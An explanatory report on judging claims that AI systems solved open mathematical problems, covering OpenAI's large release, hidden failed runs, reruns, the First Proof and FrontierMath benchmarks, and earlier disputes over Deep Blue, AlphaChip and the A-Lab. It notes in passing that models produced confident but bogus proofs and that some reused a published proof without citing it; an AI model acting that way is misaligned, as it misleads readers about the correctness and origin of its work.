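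OpenAI said the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate would cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI also said that a single agent working from a single prompt had produced almost every result, according to a Scientific American passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). One exception was the theorem about the zeros of the zeta function, which OpenAI did not obtain by the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more computing.

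OpenAI said it drew on AGMAI's recommendations. Its figure of 4,000 partly meets the group's request for an account of failures in large releases. The table lists what else someone judging the claim would need.

| Subject | What OpenAI disclosed | What a judge still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | About 4,000 posed | The list, and how OpenAI compiled it |
| Runs | One agent and one prompt for almost every result | The number of runs on each problem |
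| Selection | That it selected from the outputs | The criteria, and what it held back |
| Prompts and reasoning | Prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results | The same for the other families, and for some failures |
| Computing | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro for the average result | The computing spent on problems with no published result |

"A single prompt" describes how a successful run began. It doesn't rule out that OpenAI ran the same prompt 50 times and kept the best output.

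OpenAI also did not say in its announcement whether the three-hour average includes unsuccessful runs. If the company spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, it used 12,000 hours, or about 32 for each published family. At Leech and colleagues' rough prices, that would cost about $1,100 to $10,800 per family. Even the higher figure is far below the $6.5 million that the Navier–Stokes run would have cost at public prices.

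### Why 9.3% is not a success rate

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%. Leech and colleagues treat this as the model's success rate and call it "insanely impressive", though lower than a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. But the two numbers measure different things.

A family of papers may contain solutions to several problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* catalogues 73 papers in 40 families in theoretical computer science, and 50 papers in 37 families in combinatorics. One of the computer science families covers both the Courtade–Kumar conjecture and the Hellinger conjecture. If OpenAI gave the model these conjectures as separate problems, that family should count as two successes.

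Many of the results are also partial. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the families and a special case for another 27%. One family includes a method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^(9/4) steps. This is a large improvement, but the main question is still open: whether the number of steps can be brought close to n², as many researchers believe.

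| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A family with a claimed full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| Any family | 372 | 9.3% |
| Any manuscript | 722 | 18% |

OpenAI's 42% figure for Lean coverage is also easy to misread. It is 300 main results divided by the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), so it is not a share of the 372 families.

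OpenAI's selection could have made the figure too low or too high. If the company left out correct solutions because they were minor or already published, the model solved more problems than the collection shows. If OpenAI chose the 4,000 from a longer list because they looked solvable, the model would do worse on open problems in general.

Outsiders also don't know how many of the 4,000 problems were really open. A list drawn from all over mathematics probably contains some problems with forgotten solutions, as the list of Erdős problems did.

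The difficulty of the problems is also unknown and probably varied enormously. OpenAI reported advances related to three of the five remaining Millennium Prize Problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the list seems to have included some of the hardest questions in mathematics. It may also have included questions that one author raised at the end of a paper and nobody pursued. The model's average success rate across such a mixture is a poor guide to its chances on either kind of problem.

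The comparison with 45% has the same weakness. The fall from 45% to 9.3% may just mean that the second list was harder, or that OpenAI was stricter about what it published. A fair comparison of two systems would give both the same problems and the same budget.

The number of successes is still informative, because repeated tries explain hundreds of results less easily than they explain one. A system that succeeded once in 1,000 runs would have needed about 372,000 runs to produce 372 results. At $100 a run, the low end of Leech and colleagues' estimate, that would have cost about $37 million. OpenAI has not ruled out that many runs, but they are hard to reconcile with its statement that almost every result came from one agent with one prompt. On at least some kinds of problem, the model very probably succeeded more often than once in 1,000 runs.

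### How mathematicians responded

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected signed comments in the days after the release. Tim Santens had thought of the theorem about the zeta function as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognized one of his own favorite techniques in two solutions to very different problems and called both solutions deeply creative. On X, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the zeta theorem would instantly receive a Fields Medal.

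These mathematicians were reacting to problems the model had solved, so their surprise is good evidence that those problems were hard, but not of how often the model fails. Xiaolei Wu's comment comes closer to showing how often it fails, because he compared the release with a list of problems that OpenAI had not chosen. Wu found almost all the major open problems in his field in the group theory section, and noted that the Whitehead conjecture was still open. However, his list was only in his head, and he did not count the problems.

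Anyone can make the same comparison with a published list. Leech and colleagues report that the collection contains apparent proofs for 90 (18%) of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. If the proofs are correct and settle the problems as stated, the model could solve at least 18% of the list, and possibly more, because OpenAI may not have posed all 500 problems and may have held some solutions back. A ranking that mathematicians had made and dated before the release would be better.

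Wu also mentioned that he had tried many times to get ChatGPT to settle a famous question that the new model answered, about an infinite group called Thompson's group F. He used other models, so his failures don't belong in OpenAI's count. But users all over the world make such attempts, and few people hear about the ones that fail. A success claimed by an individual user therefore also comes from an unknown number of attempts, even if that person tried only once.

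Henry Wilton was much more critical. He wrote that OpenAI had not shared how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed, and that any serious scientific discussion of its tools requires this information. OpenAI had given the approximate number of problems, but he was right that outsiders could not calculate a failure rate from it.

Other mathematicians complained that they could not use the model, and TechSpot reports that some questioned whether they could build on the findings without it. OpenAI replied that it was working to release the model responsibly, and that it had to keep testing internal models on mathematics to develop better tools. These reasons don't explain why it withheld the list of problems. The problems were presumably public already, so publishing the list would not spoil them as tests for later models.

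The Association for Human Mathematics, which called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, denied that the release advanced the subject. It argued that mathematicians had not asked for the work and that publishing more than 700 files at once was "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship.

Many reactions were mixed. Nicholas Williams welcomed the new facts but was sad that solving problems might no longer distinguish mathematicians. Henry Bradford worried that talented young people would lose the incentive to spend years learning the craft. More than three dozen mathematicians spoke to The Verge, and Signal Desk quotes the words "overwhelming", "surreal" and "unprecedented" from their descriptions.

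### What a usable account of attempts contains

A usable account lets an outsider calculate a success rate and see what it refers to. It needs five things:

1. The list of problems, fixed before the first run, and the rule for choosing them.
2. The number of runs on each problem, with the version of the model.
3. The rule for stopping.
4. The outputs that the claimant rejected or held back, with reasons.
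5. The total cost, including failures.

A lab that doesn't want competitors to know which problems it is targeting can publish a cryptographic hash of its problem list before it starts and the list itself afterward. It could also use someone else's list. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems with published rules, which admit a problem only if a computer can verify the solution. To enter the "moderately interesting" tier, a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. Requiring computer verification makes solutions easy to check but excludes many problems whose solution would be a long proof, so a score on this collection would not represent mathematics as a whole.

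In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems that the First Proof organizers had chosen. The results in OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) therefore have a clear denominator of ten. The number of attempts is less clear, because staff used successive versions of the model during its training and sometimes suggested that it retry an approach. The significance of a score like "five out of ten" would depend on whether each problem had one run or staff had returned to the hard ones for a week.

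If a lab runs a system until it succeeds, then reports one success in however many runs it took, it will on average overstate the success rate. If the true rate is 1%, the reported rate will average about 4.7%, because a few lucky early successes produce very high figures, such as 100% for a success on the first run and 50% for one on the second. The lab can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance. If it has already stopped at the first success, it should say so in its report.

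**Rejected outputs** help a reader decide how far to trust papers that have no formal proof. For example, a model might correctly solve 350 problems and write a plausible but false proof for every other problem it receives. Suppose reviewers accept all the correct proofs and catch 99% of the false ones, however many problems the lab posed. If the lab posed 500 problems, they would accept one or two false proofs. If it posed 4,000, they would accept about 36, and roughly one accepted paper in 11 would be wrong.

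The price of the successful run helps someone who wants to repeat it, but estimating the cost of a new theorem requires dividing the total spending, including failed attempts, by the number of successes.

Even a properly calculated success rate may not show how much help a system had, which is one reason to combine these five items with the record of human help that Jiang and colleagues want. Two systems might both solve 10% of the problems on a list, but one might have had an expert correcting its mistakes throughout.

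### How leaving out runs changes the score

A claimant can report every success accurately and still produce almost any score by deciding which failures to leave out. Suppose a lab gives its model 200 open problems, once each, with these outcomes:

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| The run crashed or ran out of time | 20 |
| The model gave no answer | 130 |
| Reviewers found an error in the proof | 22 |
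| The proof was correct, but the solution was already published | 8 |
| The proof was correct and new, but covered only a special case | 8 |
| The proof was correct, new and complete | 12 |

The lab completely solved 12 of 200 open problems, or 6%. Leaving out the crashes raises this to 6.7%. If the lab counts only the 50 problems for which the model produced a proof, the rate is 24%. If it also counts every correct proof as a success, the rate is 56%. Each rate has a reasonable use. The 56% is how often the model's proofs were correct, which matters to someone deciding whether to read one, but it would be very misleading as the share of open problems the model can solve.

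Google DeepMind's Erdős screening is a real example of the same effect. Its 63 technically correct answers make up 31.5% of the 200 that people could grade conclusively, but only 9% of the 700 problems the agent received.

Crashed runs are the hardest to treat fairly. Excluding them does little harm if the crashes are unrelated to the problems, for example if a power cut stopped 20 runs at random. But hard problems tend to need longer runs, which have more time to crash or hit a limit, so excluding crashed runs can remove the hardest problems from the score. In the example, counting all 20 as failures gives 6%, and counting them all as successes gives 16%. The lab can publish both figures, or rerun the 20 problems and report the second attempts separately.

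## Repeating the result or testing the model on unpublished problems

Even a full account of failed attempts comes from the claimant. For independent evidence, an outsider can rerun the system on the same problem or test it on problems whose solutions are still unpublished. A rerun gives more direct evidence about the original claim, but it is hard to do properly.

### What a rerun needs

A proper rerun needs exactly the same version of the model, as well as the same harness, prompts, tools and budget. If any of these differs, the claimant can blame a failure on the difference, as Google did when other researchers could not match its chip-design results. The version is easy to get wrong because companies update models without renaming them. In the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI switched partway through to a version with more training, so an exact rerun would need both versions and the time of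 the switch.

An outsider who gets all of this right may still see different output. *ChainCheck* (2026) added new records to a set that the language model Gemma had already scored. The software sorted records by length before batching them, so the old records ended up in different batches. That alone changed the old records' scores enough to fail a preset check, although repeated runs with identical batches gave identical scores. A company that serves a model to many customers also batches their requests, and an outsider can't control the grouping. In a long proof attempt, a tiny numerical difference can change one word and then everything after it. A rerun should therefore try to reproduce the success rate rather than the exact text.

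One failed rerun says little about that rate. Suppose a judge thinks two explanations equally likely: the model succeeds in 30% of runs, as the claimant says, or it succeeds in only 1% without some help that the claimant left out. One failure lowers the chance that the claimant is right from 50% to

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.99) ≈ 41%.

A single success would raise the judge's estimate to 97%, while ten failures in a row would lower it to 3%, so one success is much stronger evidence than one failure.

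The judge can do this calculation only if the claimant has stated a success rate. If the stated rate is one success in 1,000 runs, ten failures would be expected. Cost is also an obstacle, since ten repeats of the Navier–Stokes run would cost about $65 million at public prices.

### Why publication spoils a rerun

Once a proof is public, a model can look it up or learn it in training. A clean rerun therefore needs a model whose training data ends before the proof came out, with no access to newer material through web search or other tools. The people running the test may also know the proof by then and could give hints in a new prompt, so they should reuse the original word for word. Because companies retire old models, a lab that wants its claim to remain testable has to keep the exact version it used.

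*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a harness that attempted ten First Proof problems after their solutions had appeared. As a precaution, the researchers kept the harness offline and removed the problem authors' descriptions of their proofs from the input. A second language model then compared the results with the published answers but did not review the proofs. For a yes-or-no question, a matching answer is weak evidence that the proof is right.

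*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used First Proof's solutions and referee reports to test software that checks proofs. The software's agents needed web search, so the researchers blocked GitHub and First Proof's website, where the reports were available. They also audited the list of sites the agents visited, which was worthwhile because there could have been copies on sites they hadn't thought to block.

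### Substitutes for an exact rerun

The best substitute is for outsiders to run the original model on the lab's computers, under supervision that protects the lab's secrets. They could choose the number of runs, read the logs and remove hints from the prompt one at a time. They would still need to know that the lab had given them the right model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that addressed this problem for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed Google model. The computer produced a report of what it had run, called an attestation, but Google's own services signed and verified it, so outsiders still had to trust Google. The pilot also ran on a single processor, whereas a run with thousands of agents would need a very large cluster. The pilot added less than 5% to the computing, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

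A later public model is the next best option, because anybody can run it many times and publish every log. But it may fail because the unreleased model was stronger, or succeed because it was trained on the published proof. A later model is therefore more useful for tests on unpublished problems than for repeating an old result.

A separate solution from another lab is the weakest evidence about the first lab's model, because it comes from a different system and outsiders again have only a company's account of what happened. It can still be good evidence that AI could solve the problem.

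### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, two companies announced solutions to the same famous problem within about a day of each other. It concerned 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there was some fixed number δ greater than zero such that no algorithm could solve every case in fewer than about 2^(δn) steps. Researchers had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard.

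OpenAI announced on 26 October that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared early the next day. In both companies' algorithms, the exponent of the running time grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which refutes ETH. Both algorithms also count the solutions rather than only checking whether one exists.

Both companies had Lean proofs, so the second result adds very little confidence that ETH is false. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the intended result and found it correct, though with a weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. He also calculated that the algorithm with OpenAI's best bound is an exhaustive search for any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so the refutation matters for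 theory but will not speed up any software.

The second result adds more support for the claim that AI systems could solve this problem. If only OpenAI had succeeded, a skeptic could have attributed its success to a secret hint, a leaked draft or one very lucky run. Those explanations are less likely when a rival with its own model and staff also solves the problem, provided the two efforts were independent.

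The evidence that the two results were independent is Anthropic's own statement. The company says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement, and it describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. But Anthropic published that date only after OpenAI announced its result. If Anthropic had posted a cryptographic hash of the argument on 16 October, outsiders could have confirmed that the argument existed by then.

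Even if the date is right, the two proofs could share a source. Both models presumably learned from much of the same literature, and OpenAI's collection of 6 October, which included new results in complexity theory, was public ten days before Anthropic's date. A judge should check whether the two proofs rely on the same recent paper. News can also travel between labs, as it did before the Navier–Stokes run. Most researchers believed ETH, so even a rumor that somebody had refuted it would have been a valuable hint. There is no public evidence that such a rumor reached either company.

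Two successes also do not show how autonomous either model was. Anthropic says its model found the core algorithm with "no human input", and that its researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Hexagon, the repository that hosts the paper, labels how well people understand the work (in this case "some parts") and displays a provenance statement, but the statement omits the prompt and the number of runs. Without the prompt, readers cannot tell whether Anthropic asked for a refutation or left the direction open.

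Anthropic could supply much better evidence fairly cheaply by running the model on the problem again. It says the model used 14 million output tokens, which would cost $700 at $50 per million, the price implied by the public cost of the Navier–Stokes run. A hundred more runs would then cost about $70,000, although Anthropic's costs may be quite different. If the company has kept the same version of the model and runs it without web access, the published proofs cannot contaminate the test.

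### How First Proof changed its rules

First Proof avoids published solutions by using questions that mathematicians have answered but not yet made public. It held three rounds in 2026.

| | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | February | 28 May to 1 June | 2 to 5 October |
| Problems | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Time limit | About a week | 24 hours for each system | 24 hours for each system |
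| Who could enter | Anyone, with any model | Four systems using public models | Five systems using public models |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Human help | Not checked | None once the run began | None once the run began |
| Disclosure | No enforced rules | Code, logs, costs, answers and referee reports | Code, logs, costs, answers and referee reports |
| Refereeing | Informal online discussion | Two or three referees per answer, one overall rating | Two or three referees per answer, three separate scores |
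| Problems solved by at least one system | About six to eight, by informal estimate | 7 | 10 |

The organizers of round one posted their answers in encrypted form, as *First Proof* (2026) explains, and released the key after the deadline. They did not specify a grading scheme. Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, reports that they set a one-week deadline because one organizer, Lauren Williams, and her coauthor had needed longer than that for their own problem. People were therefore unlikely to finish in time without AI, though they could still guide a model.

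The public sent in many answers. Williams said a model would produce a confident solution about 90% of the time, and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto found that most of those he looked at were bogus. Among the better answers, OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems people had picked the best of a few attempts, and that the process was "not as clean as we would like". The organizers later discussed the best answers from public systems in *First Proof Solutions and Comments* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues). Williams estimated that six to eight problems had been solved, according to Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026).

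According to Harvard FAS, the organizers had found some solutions nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much mathematicians had guided the AI. They therefore ran round two themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they copied each system onto a fresh rented computer, gave it all ten problems and collected whatever it had written when it stopped or reached 24 hours. Participants could not choose among outputs or ask for another try. For ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the organizers used one prompt, supplied by OpenAI, to request a complete and rigorous proof for each of the ten problems. The prompt contained no mathematics beyond the question itself.

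The organizers also turned down offers to test companies' most advanced internal models. They wanted to inform people about models the public could use, and they required permission to publish the code and logs. Thirty experts refereed the 39 answers, which were labeled with animal names instead of the systems' names. Nature called round two the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

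In the best answer of round two, one system solved a problem about random processes by a method that differed from the authors' and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. Most of the successful systems also failed to credit earlier work properly. Three of them solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two did not cite the proof at all, although they reused even its labels. Referees said a human author's paper would probably have been rejected for this.

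All three answers still passed. The organizers had told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its citations were. A reader who saw only the rating could not tell whether a proof cited its sources properly or borrowed from them without credit.

In round three, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory* gives the scale for correctness, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. An unanswered problem scores zero. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, a system with probability q of being right would expect to score

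q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1,

so it should answer only if q is above one half. Negative marks thus discourage the confident false proofs that overwhelmed round one. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right.

First Proof (2026) announced the results on 14 October. ProofCouncil, an academic harness that uses several models, solved nine problems for $1,888. Its main base model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved seven by itself for $36. MerLean, another academic harness, also uses GPT-6 Astra, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), but it solved only four. Since these three systems share a base model but scored differently, it would be a mistake to credit any of their scores to the model alone. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none for about $2,000.

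ProofCouncil's other scores were much less impressive. First Proof reports that a third of its answers had negative average scores for exposition. Referees judged the citations adequate in seven of its ten answers, compared with four of the ten from GPT-6 Astra alone. A mathematician who wants to know whether a statement is true would care most about the nine correct answers, but one who hopes to learn a method from the proof should give at least as much weight to the exposition scores.

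### What ten problems can and cannot show

A score of nine out of ten is compatible with a long-run success rate from about 55% to nearly 100%, at the 95% confidence level. Small samples also make it hard to measure progress. First Proof reported that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems in round three than in round two, which implies earlier scores of seven and five. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best score in round two at "six or seven". If two systems each solved 60% of such problems in the long run, their scores on ten problems would still differ by two or more about half the time. The newer models may well be better, but these scores are weak evidence of it. However, the gap between nine and zero in round three is far too large to be luck.

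Combining the three rounds would not give a reliable larger sample, because the problems, proof lengths, entrants and grading all changed between rounds, and the total for round one is not based on formal grades.

How the organizers choose problems also affects the scores. Before round two, they gave the candidate problems to several public models for up to 30 minutes each. Those models solved none of the ten problems eventually used. This screening kept out routine questions, so a system's score should be lower than its success rate on ordinary research problems. The limit on proof length has the opposite effect, because it excludes problems that need a long argument.

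With only ten problems, a software fault can lose a system a tenth of its score. ProofCouncil produced no answer to one problem in round two because of a technical issue. The team behind Momus, a Princeton harness, reported that timing faults had corrupted parts of its run. A judge assessing the underlying model's ability should treat such failures separately from false proofs, but someone choosing a tool has good reason to count them against the system.

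Leaks are hard to prevent even when nobody has formally published a solution. In round one, the leak was Hairer's forgotten partial proof. Before round two, a language model found a reference that led quickly to a solution of one candidate problem, and the organizers dropped the problem at its author's request. They also asked contributors not to discuss their problems with AI systems except through a service that did not retain the data. For that reason, they left ChatGPT 5.5 Pro out of their preliminary tests.

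An unpublished solution can also be very close to published work. Schwartz knew that a model might connect the problem to his earlier paper and adapt its proof. He thought a good graduate student who knew the paper could solve the problem fairly quickly, but someone who didn't know it might need years. For three of the systems, then, the problem tested the ability to find and adapt a known argument, which is valuable but different from the ability to invent one.

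First Proof's problems are also much easier than the famous ones, at least for people. Contributors to round two reported spending from a few hours to four or five months on a solution, whereas the cycle double cover conjecture had been open for more than 50 years. The time people spent on a problem also poorly predicts how hard AI will find it. Larry Guth estimated that the metric geometry problem, on which every system failed, took him about two weeks at a third of his working time. The problem about random processes took its contributors four or five weeks, but an AI system found a new way to solve it.

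A good score in First Proof therefore makes it more believable that a system can do original mathematics without help, but does not show that it solved a particular famous problem that way. The score also applies only to the system tested. The models behind the Navier–Stokes proof and the two ETH refutations were unreleased, so First Proof's rules would have excluded them. Its 24-hour limit would also have stopped the Navier–Stokes run less than a third of the way through.

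Each set of problems loses most of its value once the solutions are public, so First Proof needs new problems and new referees for each round. It plans a fourth round for January 2027.

### FrontierMath and access to the questions

Keeping problems unpublished is not enough if the company being tested can see them. FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, consisted of several hundred original problems that Epoch kept almost entirely secret. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch did not disclose until around then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

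OpenAI had commissioned and owned the main set of 300 problems, and it had access to most of the questions and answers. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement sooner, and admitted it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. At the time of the o3 announcement, Epoch was still preparing 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI.

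There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a company can benefit from access to test questions without training on them. It can compare several versions of a model on the questions and announce the best result, or adjust the harness until the score rises. Outsiders could not rule this out, and the mathematicians had lost the chance to decide whether to contribute on those terms.

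In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and found that it solved only about 10% of the problems. This doesn't prove that the earlier score was improper, because the public version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and the two tests may also have used different harnesses, amounts of computing and sets of problems. Any of these could explain much of the gap, so a rerun has to keep them all the same.

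First Proof also takes money from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but its organizers kept the questions from them until testing began. The questions then had to pass through the companies' servers, where the models run. By that point, each system had only 24 hours left and nobody could adjust it. The organizers disclosed the donations when they published the results, described them as unrestricted, and said that none of the money pays the editorial board.

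## How earlier disputes were judged

People were arguing about how much a machine had done by itself long before AI proved famous conjectures. Four well-documented disputes concern IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, a chip-design method that Google published in 2021, a robotic materials laboratory in 2023 and the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In all four, outsiders had to judge a claim while the claimant held much of the evidence.

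### Deep Blue's second game

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, easily beat an earlier version of IBM's Deep Blue in 1989 (Schaeffer and Plaat, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, 1997). He beat Deep Blue in February 1996. In the rematch in New York in May 1997, he won the first game but lost the second, and he lost the match 3½–2½. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he resigned the second game in a position he might have drawn.

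Kasparov thought some of Deep Blue's play looked human, and he asked IBM for its log. A chess program's log typically lists the moves it considered, how it scored them and how long it searched. If the log showed that Deep Blue's own search had chosen a disputed move, there would be no need to suppose that a person had suggested it.

*Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, a news report from the end of the match, gives IBM's response. Chung-Jen Tan, who led the Deep Blue team, said the computer had no human help during the games. The day before the final game, IBM agreed to place a copy of the logs with a neutral party. After that game, the company said it would not release the logs to Kasparov or the public, although Tan thought parts of them might eventually appear in scientific journals. IBM later put the logs on the web.

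By then, readers could use the logs to check whether the machine's calculations supported each move Kasparov disputed, but not whether anyone had edited the file. IBM had held the log of game two for six days before it agreed to deposit a copy, so even a match between the deposited and published versions would not have ruled out edits made during those days. Rerunning the machine from the same positions would have been a better test, but IBM retired Deep Blue after the match.

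Tan's denial covered only what happened during the games. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, describes his opponent as a computer together with programmers and chess experts who altered it between games. So people did help Deep Blue between games, and the dispute was about whether anyone intervened during play. Claims about open problems need a similar distinction between managing a run, as OpenAI's staff did on Navier–Stokes, and supplying mathematical ideas.

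No independent party ever ruled on Kasparov's suspicion, and the result of the match stood. No evidence has emerged that a person chose any of the computer's moves, but that is mostly because nobody could look for it. IBM could have removed much of the doubt by giving the log to a neutral expert as soon as game two ended.

### Google's chip placement

A computer chip contains large components called macros, such as blocks of memory. Where they go affects the chip's wiring length, speed and power use. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) described a Google system that learned by trial and error where to place macros. They claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers on every key measure.

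*Nature* published the paper with a favorable commentary by the chip-design researcher Andrew Kahng, which Nature Asia quoted in its press release. Kahng later retracted the commentary and became the senior author of the main attempt to replicate the work.

Critics wanted the code and the chip designs. Google's researchers had promised the code on reasonable request, and in January 2022 the company released software it later named AlphaChip. But Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, found that outsiders could not read the code for two essential parts, one of which calculated the score the system optimizes. The team had to reverse-engineer both. In a later revision, they wrote that neither the code nor the data was fully available as of November 2025.

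Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, put the case against Google most strongly. He cross-checked two evaluations and concluded that Google's method did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Annealing is a decades-old technique that tries random changes, keeps those that help and sometimes accepts one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. Cheng and colleagues wrote one of the evaluations. Markov had helped write the other while at Google, and Google's researchers complained that he had not disclosed this.

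Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that Cheng and colleagues had not run the method that *Nature* published. Their most serious objection was about pre-training, in which the system practices on other chips before the test. On one processor design, a system without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one could produce in six. Cheng and colleagues had done no pre-training at all. Their revised study addressed most of Google's objections:

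| Issue | Google's paper | First replication | Revised replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 chip blocks, for 48 hours | None | Google's own pre-trained model, released in August 2024 |
| Processes collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8, with the same batch size as Google |
| Length of training | Until it stopped improving | Stopped too early, according to Google | Twice the number of rounds Google suggested |
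| Manufacturing technology | Under 7 nanometers | 45 and 12 nanometers | Added 7-nanometer designs |

Cheng and colleagues used Google's technical documents to justify the settings that still differed. Google had recommended a setup with eight graphics processors and had described extra collecting processes as a way to speed up training.

They then compared AlphaChip, starting from Google's pre-trained model, with annealing on nine tests (three designs, each in three manufacturing technologies). Annealing produced shorter wiring in seven tests and scored better in six on the measure AlphaChip is trained to improve. AlphaChip had better overall timing in six of the nine. Human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of the six tests on larger designs. AlphaChip also needed far more computing. On one design it used about 21,500 processor-hours, counting each graphics processor as ten ordinary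 ones, while annealing used about 900.

Google had also called it unfair to compare its method with commercial software released years later. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried three versions of one commercial program, the oldest from 2019, on a single design. All three produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip.

These results are strong evidence that AlphaChip does not clearly improve on older methods for the designs outsiders can test. They don't directly refute Google's claims about its own chips, because those designs are private. Goldie and colleagues report that Google used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of its AI processors. They also describe a blind internal study in which AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with a few ties. Software licenses prohibit Google from publishing such comparisons in full, so readers can't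 check the scores.

*Nature* added an editor's note in September 2023 warning readers that it was investigating the performance claims. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum by Google's researchers. Goldie and colleagues say the journal found entirely in their favor, quoting its conclusion that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov disagreed, and Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* quotes him as writing that none of the major concerns had been addressed.

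According to Google's timeline, *Nature* finished its investigation in April 2024, four months before Google released the pre-trained model. The reviewers therefore could not have considered the revised replication, which is the best outside evidence on the question. The scientific dispute continued after the journal's decision.

None of the main participants was neutral. Google's researchers were defending their own method, and Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov worked for a company that licenses competing tools. Kahng was also the senior author of RePlAce, one of the methods Google said it had beaten. So it helps that anyone can download Cheng and colleagues' scripts and rerun the tests. A single rerun may not be enough, though, because AlphaChip's training sometimes worked and sometimes failed on the same machine with the same design and random seed.

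### The A-Lab's new materials

In November 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced that an automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted in 17 days. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) wrote that AI chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products by X-ray diffraction. Crystals scatter X-rays in patterns that depend on how their atoms are arranged, and the software adjusts a model of the crystal until the model's calculated pattern fits the measured one.

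Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected within days. He told VentureBeat (*AI meets materials science*) that some of the models were "utterly, completely different" from the data. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the leaders of the A-Lab project, responded in December with additional data. Chemistry World (2024) reports that Ceder agreed a person could fit the patterns better, but said the team had wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a reasonable aim for a test of automation, but it doesn't answer the objection that the software had misidentified the products.

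Critics could go further because the A-Lab team had published plots of the diffraction patterns. Leeman, Liu and colleagues, including Palgrave, converted the plots back into numbers for *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). Their software had trouble detecting the green dots that marked the measurements, so they reconstructed the measurements by adding the fitted curve to the plotted difference between the fit and the data. They admitted that the reconstructed data were poorer than the originals, but the data were good enough to repeat the analysis with the software the A-Lab had used.

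They found at least one kind of error in 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes:

| Error | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The model fitted the measurements very poorly | 18 |
| The fit used a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were arranged in the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound was already in the standard database | 3 |

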